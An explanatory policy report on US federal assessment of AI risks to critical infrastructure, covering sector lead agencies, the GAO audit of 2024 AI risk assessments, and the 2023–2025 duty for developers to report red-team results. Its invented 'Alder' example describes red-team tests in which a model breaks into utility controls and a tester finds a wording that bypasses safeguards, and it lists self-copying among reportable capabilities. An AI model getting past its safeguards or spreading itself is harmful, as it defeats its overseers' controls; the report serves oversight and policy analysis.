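# How US federal agencies assess AI risks to critical infrastructure and use developers' security test results

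## Who protects US infrastructure, and what AI developers test

Critical infrastructure is the US government's name for the systems the country cannot do without, such as power grids, waterworks, banks, hospitals and telephone networks. A group of federal agencies assesses what could harm these systems and helps protect them, and since 2023 that work has included artificial intelligence. Developers, the private companies that train AI models, hold much of the evidence because they test what their models can do. The agencies own little of the infrastructure and do not build the leading models, and in many cases they have no power to give orders about either. A mix of agreements, orders, rules and laws determines how test results get from developers to officials and what officials can do with them.

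### Sixteen sectors and their lead agencies

Under a definition Congress passed in 2001, shortly after the September 11 attacks, critical infrastructure means systems and assets, physical or virtual, so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The government divides this infrastructure into 16 sectors, each with a lead agency, formally called a sector risk management agency. The list below comes from the *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*, which President Biden issued in April 2024.

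| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Department of Homeland Security (DHS) | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
| DHS with the General Services Administration | Government services and facilities |
| DHS with the Department of Transportation | Transportation systems |
| Department of Defense | Defense industrial base |
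| Department of Energy | Energy |
| Department of the Treasury | Financial services |
| Department of Health and Human Services | Healthcare and public health |
| Department of Agriculture with Health and Human Services | Food and agriculture |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater systems |

President Trump ordered a review of the memorandum in March 2025. A year later, the administration had not published the policies that were to follow from the review, according to *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a survey by the Congressional Research Service.

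A lead agency is its sector's everyday contact in the federal government. It assesses risks, passes on warnings and offers technical help. Congress expanded these duties in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021. According to GAO, the audit office of Congress, the act added risk assessment and emergency preparedness to the duties set out in a key earlier directive.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created inside DHS in 2018, does the lead-agency work for the sectors assigned to DHS. It is also the national coordinator for all 16 sectors, which makes it responsible for dangers that spread from one sector to another. Even a small accident can have effects across sectors. In January 2019, on the coldest day of the year, a fire at a gas pumping station in rural Michigan led the governor to ask residents to turn down their thermostats to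 keep the gas system from collapsing, and carmakers halted production. *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action* (Geller, 2026) describes an internal memo that includes understanding such risky links among the agency's goals for fiscal 2027.

The federal government has at times done a poor job of deciding what counts as critical. DHS's first national database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and the department's inspector general found that it included petting zoos and water parks.

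### Why so many federal powers are advisory

Most critical infrastructure belongs to private companies and other non-federal owners. Since a 1998 directive from President Clinton, federal policy has relied on voluntary partnership with them. Owners decide how much risk to accept at their sites and how much to spend on reducing it, while agencies inform, coordinate and persuade. A company pays the full cost of stronger defenses, but much of the benefit goes to others. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2011 study in which a company's own cost-benefit analysis was the most important factor in its decision to invest. In 2023, lead-agency officials told auditors that they had trouble seeing security problems in their sectors because participation was voluntary and they had few or no resources set aside for the work.

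CISA's binding powers are narrow. It can order federal agencies to fix flaws in their computer systems. When it finds a vulnerable system online, it can subpoena the internet provider to identify the owner so it can warn them. It also enforced anti-terrorism standards at chemical plants until July 2023, when that program lapsed even though the House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it.

Other agencies can require more, and they are not always the lead agency for their sector. DHS leads the nuclear sector, for example, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission writes and enforces the safety rules for civilian reactors. The Secretary of Energy can give orders to grid operators during a declared grid security emergency. The Transportation Security Administration held legal authority over pipeline security for years but preferred not to use it. After a ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline disrupted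 gasoline supplies on the East Coast for nearly a week in 2021, the agency issued binding directives that required pipeline operators to report cyber incidents, name a security coordinator and submit the results of risk assessments.

Voluntary partnerships also depend on confidentiality, since few operators will describe their weak points in an open meeting. The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, a DHS framework, let officials and companies talk in confidence from 2006 until DHS ended it in March 2025. Its replacement, ANCHOR-CI, followed in July 2026 and will run for two years unless the Secretary of Homeland Security extends it, according to HSToday's *CISA Announces New Advisory Council to Strengthen Partnerships and Secure Critical Infrastructure*.

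CISA now has less help to offer infrastructure operators. The head of the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, blamed "severe budget cuts" for the agency's retreat (quoted in Geller, 2026, *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*). AI also does not seem to be a top priority for CISA, since its October 2026 strategic plan mentions AI only briefly (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*).

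### Three ways AI can do harm

In April 2024, DHS published AI guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators. The guidelines sort AI risks into three types, which CISA drew from assessments that lead agencies and regulators had completed that January, according to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*.

Attackers can use AI to plan physical attacks or to break into more computer networks than they could by hand. Examples in *Security Snippets*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, include autonomous malware and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access). Attackers can also target AI that an operator relies on, for instance by manipulating its data so that it overlooks a fault. An operator's AI can also fail without an attack. The official wording for this type of risk, given in SecurityWeek's *CISA Rolls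 Out New Guidelines to Mitigate AI Risks*, covers deficiencies in how people plan, build or run an AI tool. Causes include poor maintenance and staff trusting the tool too much.

The evidence for each type comes from a different source. The developer of a frontier model (one at or near the highest level of capability at the time) can test whether the model would help an attacker, but may have no connection with the system a water utility uses to forecast demand. Whether that forecast fails in a heat wave depends on the utility's software, data and staff. Much of the AI in infrastructure is this older, predictive kind. Operators have used it for years to detect intruders on their networks, according to a workshop report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. The report also describes large differences between operators in money and expertise, and finds no equivalent for AI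 of the well-established channels through which operators share cybersecurity information.

The DHS guidelines for operators are voluntary. In November 2024, the department followed them with a voluntary framework that also gave roles to AI developers and cloud companies, as Akin's *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) explains. DHS wrote the framework with an advisory board on AI safety and security, and abolished the board in March 2025.

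### What developers learn from their tests

A developer's safety testing produces at least four kinds of information, which people often speak of as one result. An invented example helps to separate them. Suppose a developer has trained a model named Alder, and an electric utility named Millbrook Electric supplies half a million people.

To find out what Alder can do, the developer's testers put a version without safeguards in a sealed-off imitation of a utility's network and tell it to break in. In 6 of 20 attempts, Alder gets from an office computer to the controllers that open and close circuit breakers, which are part of the utility's operational technology (the computers and controllers that run physical machinery). This figure matters most to officials who judge threats to the whole country, such as those at CISA, the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency (NSA), which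 gathers electronic intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. They would ask whether a competent criminal gang could already do as well, and how soon other models will catch up. Millbrook can take the figure as a warning, but the utility can't use it to work out which of its own machines to fix.

Alder may be able to do something dangerous but refuse to do it for a stranger. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and they add filters and monitoring. They test how well these safeguards resist misuse by red-teaming, which means trying to make a system fail or do harm, as an adversary would. (Many people also use the term for tests of dangerous capabilities.) Suppose the red team sends Alder 1,000 disguised requests for help in attacking a substation and gets useful help with three. Then one tester finds a wording that works almost every time. An official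 assessing whether Alder is fit for release needs to know this, and so do government testers, who can try the wording themselves. Hardly anyone else should have the wording until the developer has fixed the weakness.

Alder is also good at reading code, and it finds a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit, in the remote-access software at Millbrook's substations. The useful facts are which product and version have the flaw and what to do about it. Millbrook can use these facts more directly than anything else the developer has learned. The software's maker has to write a fix, and until it exists, an attacker could use the same facts just as well. CISA, which already funds the main public catalog of known flaws, can alert every operator that uses the product. Millbrook has to install the fix, perhaps after waiting for a planned shutdown.

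Finally, the developer can test how well Alder itself is protected from theft. A model's abilities are in its weights, the numbers that training produces. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters and train away its refusals. If the developer hires a security firm to attempt a theft and the firm reaches the server that stores the weights, that finding is a matter for counterintelligence, which the FBI leads for critical infrastructure. Millbrook does not need the details, and publishing them would mainly help thieves.

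An official who saw only one of these results could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Somebody could steal the model and remove its safeguards entirely, so three successes in 1,000 requests is less reassuring than it sounds. None of the four results shows whether Alder would draft sound instructions for switching lines on and off if Millbrook installed it in its control room. Finding that out would take a trial on Millbrook's own system.

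### Where a duty comes from

A developer might share all this out of goodwill or commercial interest. If it is obliged to share, the obligation usually comes from a voluntary agreement, an executive order, an agency rule or a statute, and each of these binds different people.

A voluntary agreement applies only to the parties that enter it, on the terms they accept. The government can create a stronger incentive by attaching conditions to its money, and the 2024 memorandum encouraged agencies to use grants, loans and purchasing this way to improve infrastructure operators' security.

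An executive order is an instruction from the president, chiefly to the executive branch. It may have the force of law when it rests on the Constitution or a statute, but such orders "usually affect private individuals only indirectly", according to a 1957 House committee report quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*. For example, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 encourages, but does not require, developers to give the government early access to their models, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders: An Introduction* notes that a later president can generally revoke an order.

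Agency rules do bind private companies, but only in the areas Congress has authorized the agency to regulate. A rule for electric utilities binds Millbrook but not Alder's developer. Changing a rule is slow because an agency usually has to give public notice and take comments first. The Federation of American Scientists' *Can a President Amend Regulations by Executive Order?* summarizes a tentative analysis that a president probably cannot skip that step by executive order.

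A statute can bind anyone under the legislature's jurisdiction, including developers, and it lasts until it expires or the legislature repeals it. States can pass their own statutes. But a statute may have little effect until an agency writes the rule that implements it. In 2022, for example, Congress told CISA to require certain infrastructure operators to report cyber incidents. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, and in February 2026 DHS was still announcing meetings to hear comments on it.

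### Four questions to ask of each arrangement

These arrangements differ so much in form that comparing them requires asking the same questions about each. The first is who runs the tests. Developers know their models best and have the most to lose from a bad result, while a government laboratory is more independent but may get less time and access. The second is what the tester hands over, which could be the model itself, the full results, or a summary that officials cannot check.

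The next question is who may see the findings. Only people with security clearances may see classified findings, which can exclude the staff of a small utility. Companies also guard trade secrets, and a 2002 law keeps certain information about vulnerabilities confidential when companies share it with DHS in good faith. The last question is what anyone must then do. In Alder's case, the developer might have to delay the release, Millbrook might have to install a fix by a certain date, or nobody might have to do anything.

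## The 2024 sector risk assessments and the audit that found them incomplete

The federal government first tried to assess AI risks in all 16 sectors in the winter of 2023–24. Section 4.3 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed on October 30, required each lead agency to send the Secretary of Homeland Security an assessment of AI risks in its sector within 90 days, and at least once a year after that. The agencies delivered the first set. GAO's auditors found that the assessments contained a good deal of information about how the sectors used AI, but none had a measure that combined how bad an event would be with how likely it was.

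### What the order required

Each assessment had to cover "potential risks related to the use of AI" in the sector, including ways that deploying AI might make infrastructure more vulnerable to critical failures, physical attacks and cyberattacks. The agencies also had to consider how to reduce those vulnerabilities, and had to coordinate with the director of CISA on risks that cross sectors. Agencies that regulate infrastructure had the same duty as lead agencies, but the order only encouraged independent regulators, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, to contribute.

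This wording mostly covers AI that operators install. A criminal who gets a chatbot to write malware is not using AI "in" the water sector in the ordinary sense. CISA took a broader view in the guide it gave the agencies in December 2023, which covered three types of AI risk, including attacks in which criminals use AI. DHS later used the same three types in its guidelines for operators.

Section 4.3 of the order could have led to binding rules. It gave DHS 180 days to write safety guidelines for owners and operators. Once those were complete, the president's national security adviser and budget director had 240 days to coordinate work on making all or suitable parts of them mandatory. DHS issued the guidelines on April 26, 2024, so the 240 days expired on December 22. The guidelines were still voluntary when the order ended four weeks later.

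### What the auditors found

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2024) covers 17 assessments by nine lead agencies, one for each sector and a separate one for elections infrastructure (voter registration databases, voting systems and polling places), which belongs to the government services and facilities sector. To set criteria for judging the assessments, the auditors reviewed federal guidance on risk, including a 2012 guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. They chose six activities that they considered the foundation of any AI risk assessment and checked the list with experts, including some at DHS.

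| Activity | Assessments that fully addressed it (of 17) | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | 2 partly |
| Identify uses of AI in the sector | 17 | – |
| Identify potential risks | 0 | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | None measured both impact and likelihood |
| Identify mitigations | 16 | 1 not at all |
| Map mitigations to risks | 0 | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

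The audit counted an assessment as fully identifying risks only if it covered the threat, the vulnerability the threat could exploit, the likelihood of that happening and the level of impact. Most covered threats, vulnerabilities and impact, but only one gave a likelihood. To evaluate the level of risk, an assessment also had to measure likelihood and impact together. None of them did this, including the one that gave a likelihood.

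The inventories of AI uses were the strongest part of the assessments. One agency reported that its sector already used AI to keep infrastructure safe, find efficiencies and support decisions, and expected it to spread to surveillance and cybersecurity. DHS counted more than 150 beneficial uses across the assessments. The agencies told DHS that their sectors had mainly adopted AI for work that was already partly automated, and that they expected more complex uses later. They also consistently thought that adversaries could use AI to extend their existing hacking techniques.

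Nearly all the agencies listed sensible precautions, such as validating AI systems before use, keeping backups, and building in a kill switch in case an attacker takes one over. But they had trouble linking precautions to specific dangers. One assessment described the risks of using AI to run communications networks and mentioned several strategies for keeping such networks reliable, without naming any of them. Another listed defenses against attacks that use AI but did not match them to particular attacks.

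GAO did not name the sectors behind these findings because the assessments might contain sensitive information. A water utility cannot tell from the audit whether its sector's assessment was the one that included a likelihood or the one that lacked a proper account of risks. The Department of Energy published a summary of its assessment, but operators mostly saw the results only indirectly, through the April 2024 guidelines.

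### How a probability changes the ranking

The likelihoods missing from the assessments can determine which precaution an operator should pay for. Suppose a water plant on a river serves 60,000 people, and its manager has two worries about AI. The first is that criminals will use an AI model to break into the plant's controllers and release a dangerous amount of lye, which many plants add in small amounts to make the water less acidic. The second is that the plant's own AI tool will set too low a dose of coagulant, a chemical that makes dirt clump together so that filters can catch it. This could happen after a violent storm if the river were muddier than anything in the tool's training data, and the town would then have to boil its drinking water for days.

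The manager can afford one safeguard this year, and each costs $50,000 a year. Separating the controllers from the office network would stop four out of five break-ins. Having staff test the water by hand after storms would catch two out of three bad doses in time.

She estimates that a poisoning would cost $20 million and a boil-water notice $600,000. If she looks only at impact, the break-in is far worse, so she would secure the network first. Most of the 2024 assessments could not have helped her go beyond this comparison.

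Then she estimates how likely each event is. She thinks there is a 1 in 500 chance of a poisoning in any given year, and a 1 in 4 chance of a bad dose.

| Risk | Cost if it happens | Chance per year | Average yearly loss | Loss the safeguard prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted break-in | $20 million | 1 in 500 | $40,000 | $32,000 |
| Wrong dose from the plant's AI tool | $600,000 | 1 in 4 | $150,000 | $100,000 |
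| AI-assisted break-in, once a more capable model is available | $20 million | 1 in 50 | $400,000 | $320,000 |

The ranking is now reversed. Testing by hand prevents $100,000 of losses a year for $50,000, while separating the networks prevents $32,000 of losses for the same money.

The last row shows that the ranking would change again if a new AI model made break-ins ten times as likely. Separating the networks would then be much the better buy. The two safeguards are equally valuable when the chance of a break-in is about 1 in 160 per year. Nobody could give the manager a precise probability, but she only needs to know whether the chance is well above or well below that.

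A manager should consider more than average losses. She could reasonably pay extra to avoid even a very unlikely event that might kill people, but she can only decide how much extra if someone has tried to estimate the odds. GAO wanted a measure that reflected both likelihood and impact, but did not insist on dollar figures or this particular calculation.

### Why the assessments fell short

The agencies told GAO that 90 days was too short. CISA held a workshop for them on November 6, 2023, but didn't issue its guide to risk categories until December, which left them at most two months to use it before the January 29, 2024 deadline.

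Most agencies also said that uses of AI were changing quickly and that they had little data on uses and risks in their sectors. CISA officials similarly said that the technology was so new that there was little history on which to base estimates, so they had concentrated on finding out how the sectors used AI and what risks came with those uses.

The third reason was the DHS template, which most of the agencies followed. It had sections for the method, the uses of AI, the risks and the mitigations. According to GAO, the template and its accompanying guidance left out the likelihood of each risk, the level of risk, and which mitigations addressed which risks.

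This last reason probably explains the most. The agencies did well on the method, the uses and the mitigations, which were all on the form, but none fully addressed what DHS had left off it. Data was scarce, but one agency still estimated a likelihood that same winter, under the same deadline. The agencies could also have made a rough ranking with poor data, as the water plant's manager found.

The audit seems a little unfair, because GAO began it in February 2024, after the agencies had submitted their assessments, and judged them on several things DHS had never asked for. But NIST's guide had been available since 2012, and likelihood is a familiar idea in risk assessment. GAO seems to have taken a similar view, since it addressed its only recommendation to DHS rather than to any of the other eight agencies.

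DHS had already begun to improve the template. In August 2024, CISA sent all the lead agencies a new version that defined threats, vulnerabilities and consequences more precisely. It included matching mitigations to uses of AI, and it encouraged agencies to put numbers on risks, for example as percentages or rankings. But it still did not fully cover likelihood or the level of risk. CISA planned more guidance and a workshop that November for the sectors it leads, but did not tell GAO whether the other agencies would also get the improvements.

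GAO recommended that DHS quickly close the remaining gaps in its form and share the revised version with every lead agency. DHS agreed and estimated that it would finish by March 31, 2025. But the second round of assessments was due at the end of January, so even if DHS met its estimate, the agencies would have completed that round on a form that still had the most important gap.

### What happened to the second round

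President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, days before the second assessments were due, ending the requirement to assess AI risks every year. Lead agencies still have a general statutory duty to assess risks and can include AI, but the statute does not require a yearly AI assessment.

At that point, AI assessments could still have continued without the 2023 order, under the April 2024 memorandum on critical infrastructure, National Security Memorandum 22. The memorandum had set up a regular cycle for managing risk. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, described its aim as working with partners to find and reduce risks within sectors, across sectors and to the nation as a whole (Easterly, in *A Plan to Protect Critical Infrastructure from 21st Century Threats*). The memorandum called for a national plan every two years, and in June 2024 DHS told lead agencies to manage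 the risks and opportunities of AI as part of the first cycle.

That cycle stopped as well. *Executive Order 14239*, which President Trump signed on March 18, 2025, gave the national security adviser 180 days to review the government's critical infrastructure policies, including the memorandum, and recommend changes. The order's text does not suspend the memorandum in the meantime, but DHS told GAO that implementation was on hold because of the review.

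GAO's public entry lists the recommendation as open and includes DHS's explanation. The 180 days ended in September 2025, but DHS did not expect the final guidance from the review until June 2026. The agencies would then need more time to plan and carry out that guidance. As of February 2026, DHS estimated that it would complete the recommendation on March 31, 2027, two years after the date it first promised (GAO).

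GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a July 20 letter to the Secretary of Homeland Security, reports that DHS had implemented 86 percent of the recommendations GAO made five years earlier, compared with 77 percent government-wide. Disregard for auditors is therefore too simple an explanation for the problems with the AI assessments. The letter, which covers the matters GAO considers most pressing, does not mention those assessments. It does mention a similar gap: CISA had not issued guidance to lead agencies on working with others to reduce cyber risks to operational technology.

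The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) was also late. The 2025 order called for it within 90 days, but it appeared in June 2026, about a year after that deadline. It promises to simplify government oversight of infrastructure, partly by "revising risk assessment requirements", but does not explain what the new requirements will be. It does not mention the 2024 memorandum, and it discusses AI only as something for the country to build and adopt.

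The 2025 order called for a National Risk Register that "identifies, articulates, and quantifies natural and malign risks" to infrastructure, for use in federal budgets and in investment by states and companies. The register could eventually supply what the 2024 assessments lacked, but it was due in November 2025, and the June 2026 strategy still described it as forthcoming. It is unclear whether the register will cover AI. An AI-assisted attack would clearly be a malign risk, but a mistake by an AI dosing tool is neither malign nor really natural. The strategy also calls for realistic assessments of risk instead of "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios", so much will depend on which AI risks officials consider realistic and what evidence they have when they decide.

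Any new round of assessments would also need help from industry. In the first round, 17 of the 18 industry councils that GAO surveyed said their lead agency had asked for their views on AI risks. These councils met with officials under the confidential partnership framework that DHS later canceled, according to HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*. FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026) reports that the replacement took more than a year to arrive. An agency trying to redo its AI assessment during that time would have had a harder time getting candid answers.

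CISA would have to write the template and look for risks across sectors. Its October 2026 strategy includes a yearlong schedule for reviewing what it can do as it rebuilds after staffing cuts, according to DiMolfetta's *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (2026). A month later, the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) described a coordinated effort that includes modernizing federal systems.

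### Why guidance is not an assessment

In November 2024, a month before the audit came out, DHS issued the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, a voluntary framework for developers, cloud companies and operators. It asks developers to evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities. CISA officials told GAO that the framework addressed the level of impact but not likelihood, so it had the same gap as the template. In May 2026, agencies issued joint guidance on AI agents, which are systems that can carry out a series of actions with little supervision.

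Guidance documents like these are useful, particularly to a small operator with no AI specialist, but they don't do the job of a risk assessment. An assessment is supposed to establish how large the danger is in a particular sector, so that people know what to do first. Guidance describes good practice, and much of it would be equally good advice whether a danger was common or very rare. Good guidance for the water plant would recommend both separating the networks and testing by hand after storms, but it wouldn't help the manager choose between them if the plant could afford only one.

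Weaknesses in the assessments can also carry over into the guidance based on them. The assessments available to DHS when it wrote its April 2024 guidelines listed many AI uses and precautions but contained almost no information on which risks were most likely. Operators who read the guidelines can't see this gap because the assessments are mostly unpublished.

### Whether the agencies used developers' test results

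Developers' test results probably played little or no part in the 2024 assessments. The sources GAO mentions are literature reviews, consultation with industry and other interested parties, and DHS's own guide to risk categories. GAO mentions no results from developers' tests and no testing by the agencies themselves. This evidence is indirect, since one assessment did not list its sources and a developer could have shared results informally. Still, if test results had shaped the assessments, a long audit of how the agencies reached their conclusions would probably include some sign of it.

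The 2023 order separately required the Commerce Department to make developers report their red-team test results to the federal government, but it did not require anyone to pass those results to the lead agencies for their assessments. The results would have come too late anyway, because Commerce had 90 days to impose the reporting duty and the agencies had the same 90 days to finish their assessments.

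The order might have done more for later rounds of assessments. It gave the Department of Energy 270 days to plan tools for testing AI models, coordinating with other lead agencies as it saw fit. At a minimum, the department had to develop tools to check whether a model's output might threaten critical infrastructure or energy security. The deadline for the plan fell in late July 2024, six months after the first assessments and six months before the second.

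Test results would have been most useful for estimating likelihood, the part that the agencies left blank. Following federal guidance, GAO defines likelihood as "the probability that a given threat is capable of exploiting a given vulnerability". A test of dangerous capabilities comes close to measuring this. It can also provide evidence about a new kind of attack before any such attacks have occurred, and CISA gave the lack of past attacks to study as one reason for the gaps.

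Alder, the invented model, got from an office computer to a utility's circuit breakers in 6 of 20 attempts. To estimate the probability of a break-in, the water plant's manager would also need to know how many people are likely to try and how her network compares with the simulated one in the test. Intelligence agencies know more about who might attack. In February 2024, US agencies and their foreign partners warned that hackers sponsored by China were trying to get into infrastructure networks so that they could attack in a crisis. The plant's engineers know more about how its network compares with the test. An assessment could have combined this information, and even a rough estimate might have shown whether the chance of a break-in was above or below 1 in 160.

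Alder's results would be no help with the dosing tool. The best evidence there is the plant's own records of what the tool did in past storms.

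## The 2023–2025 requirement to report red-team results

Section 4.2 of the 2023 executive order that required the sector assessments was also the only federal attempt so far to compel AI developers to hand over security test results. The Commerce Department surveyed some developers and proposed a permanent rule, but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Almost everything the developers reported is still secret.

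### What developers had to report

The duty applied to companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to do so. The White House used this term for general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (weights) that are good at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Models that someone could easily modify to be good at such tasks also counted. One example in the definition is a model that makes powerful cyberattacks possible by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Models with safeguards were not exempt, which was sensible because a thief could remove the safeguards with further training.

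Commerce had to ask these companies about their training plans and how they protected training runs from tampering. It also had to ask who owned and held the weights and how the company guarded them. Finally, it had to ask for the results of red-team tests and for what the company had done in response. NIST was supposed to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, developers had to report any tests of whether a model could:

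- make biological weapons easier for non-state groups to obtain or use
- find software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them
- use software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- copy or spread itself

In the invented example, most of what Alder's developer learned would have fallen under one of these headings. The break-in test concerned the use of software vulnerabilities, and the attempted theft concerned the security of the weights.

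But the order did not require a developer to run any tests. It covered red-teaming that a company "has conducted", so a developer that had never tried its model on a utility's network would have had no such results to report. The order also did not set a pass mark, so a developer had to report an alarming result but could still release the model.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

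### How much computing is 10²⁶ operations?

Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, meaning basic steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication or an addition. A developer can estimate its total with a common rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, on average a little less than a word. When a model processes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations, one multiplication and one addition. (Commerce later proposed counting operations the same way.) Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations per parameter.

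Suppose Alder has 500 billion parameters and its developer trains it on 20 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold. With 40 trillion tokens it would take 1.2 × 10²⁶, and the developer would have to report. A model of this size crosses the threshold at about 33 trillion tokens. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and only that fraction goes into the formula, so a very large model can stay below the threshold.

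The threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chip when Biden signed the order. Such a cluster would need eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations at full speed, or about a month at 40 percent of its maximum, a more realistic figure for training.

These thresholds were high. Commerce wrote in September 2024 that the model threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" (Federal Register, 2024). The requirement was aimed mainly at models that developers had not yet finished.

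### Why computing power is a weak guide to hacking ability

A developer knows roughly how much computing it will use before training starts. A threshold based on test scores could not have given officials the same early notice, because a model can't be tested before it exists. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* calls a computing threshold a proxy for a model's capabilities. It is a fair proxy over a wide range, since a model trained with a thousand times as much computing as another of the same generation will usually be better at most things, including hacking.

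The proxy is much less reliable near the threshold. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing, so models trained just under a fixed limit can become more dangerous each year. The training material also matters. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations, mostly on video, might be useless for breaking into a network, while a smaller one trained intensively on code and hacking exercises could be very good at it. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which costs far less than repeating the original training.

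The threshold also leaves out computing done after training. If testers gave Alder better tools and let it work for a day instead of an hour, it might reach the circuit breakers in 12 of 20 attempts instead of 6, with no extra training.

For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. It had no lower threshold for models that specialize in hacking. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 relies on a classified test of cyber capabilities instead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

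### The proposed rule of September 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls for the Commerce Department, released its proposal on September 9, 2024. Under Secretary Alan Estevez said it would help the government "understand the capabilities and security of our most advanced AI systems" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers*, 2024).

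The bureau kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but applied it to each training run, whereas the order had applied it to the model. A company that downloaded someone else's large model and trained it for another 10²⁴ operations on hacking exercises would apparently have had nothing to report. The bureau left biological models to a separate survey. For clusters, it tripled the minimum network speed and no longer required all the machines to be in one data center.

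| What a company had to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notify the bureau of large training runs and clusters, including plans for the next six months | April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15 |
| Answer the bureau's questions | 30 days after receiving them |
| Correct an incomplete notice or answer | 14 days after the bureau points it out |
| Answer follow-up questions | 7 days, with extensions on request |
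| Confirm that it has nothing new to report | Every quarter for seven quarters after its last notice of a large run or cluster |

The bureau's questions had to cover the topics in the order but could also cover others. Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, considered this flexibility important because it let officials change their questions as they learned more about the technology. He also contrasted developers' voluntary promises to share safety information with the rule, which would have exposed companies that ignored it to civil and criminal penalties.

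The burden on companies looks modest. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that they would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports, or about 330 hours each if there were 15.

A more serious weakness was that the schedule was not tied to a model's release. Suppose the developer finishes training Alder on April 20, completes its red-teaming in late May and releases the model on June 10. It lists the training run in its July 15 notice, the bureau sends questions a few days later, and the results arrive in mid-August, two months after the release. The bureau might have learned of some early findings by asking questions after the April notice, but the proposal did not require a developer to volunteer an alarming result between rounds.

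The bureau relied on the Defense Production Act, the legal basis for the reporting requirement, to keep companies' information confidential. The Act prohibits officials from publishing or disclosing this kind of business information unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defense. Companies were to email their quarterly notices to the bureau. The bureau acknowledged that the answers would be "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how it should collect and store them.

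### What Commerce collected

By then, Commerce had collected some information. On January 26, 2024, just before the order's 90-day deadline, the bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use models. Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) covers a talk in which Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the plan. Three days after the survey went out, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) stated that Commerce had used the Act to compel reports of "vital information, especially AI safety test results". The statement probably meant only that companies had a duty to answer, since few could have replied within three days.

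The best evidence that companies did report results is from October 2024. In *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), the Department of Commerce stated that companies had notified it of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters. It did not disclose how many companies had responded, which models they had tested or what they had found. If hardly any model in use had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, some of the results may have concerned smaller or unfinished models. The survey could cover those because the bureau chose whom to ask.

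This was a single survey, which the bureau called a pilot. Even if every company answered fully, officials could have learned only what developers knew in early 2024, and they needed the rule to get regular updates.

Public comments on the rule closed on October 11, 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election. Bullock wrote that month that reporting requirements were "here to stay" unless the next administration changed course. It did change course, and there is no sign that the bureau ever finalized or formally withdrew the rule.

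President Trump's revocation ended the instruction to collect the information but not the legal power to do so. Commerce gets its survey authority from the Act through an older executive order, 13603, so it could in principle send out another survey. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Trump has said the government can already rein in AI threats with the Act and existing national security laws. But as of September 2026, the Act was due to expire that December.

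### Can a law about industrial supply support the duty?

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the government could get private industry to produce what the country needed for its defense. The strongest powers are in Title I, which lets the president require companies to fill defense orders before others and, in some circumstances, to accept contracts. Biden used a milder power, section 705 in Title VII, which lets the president require reports that are "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense.

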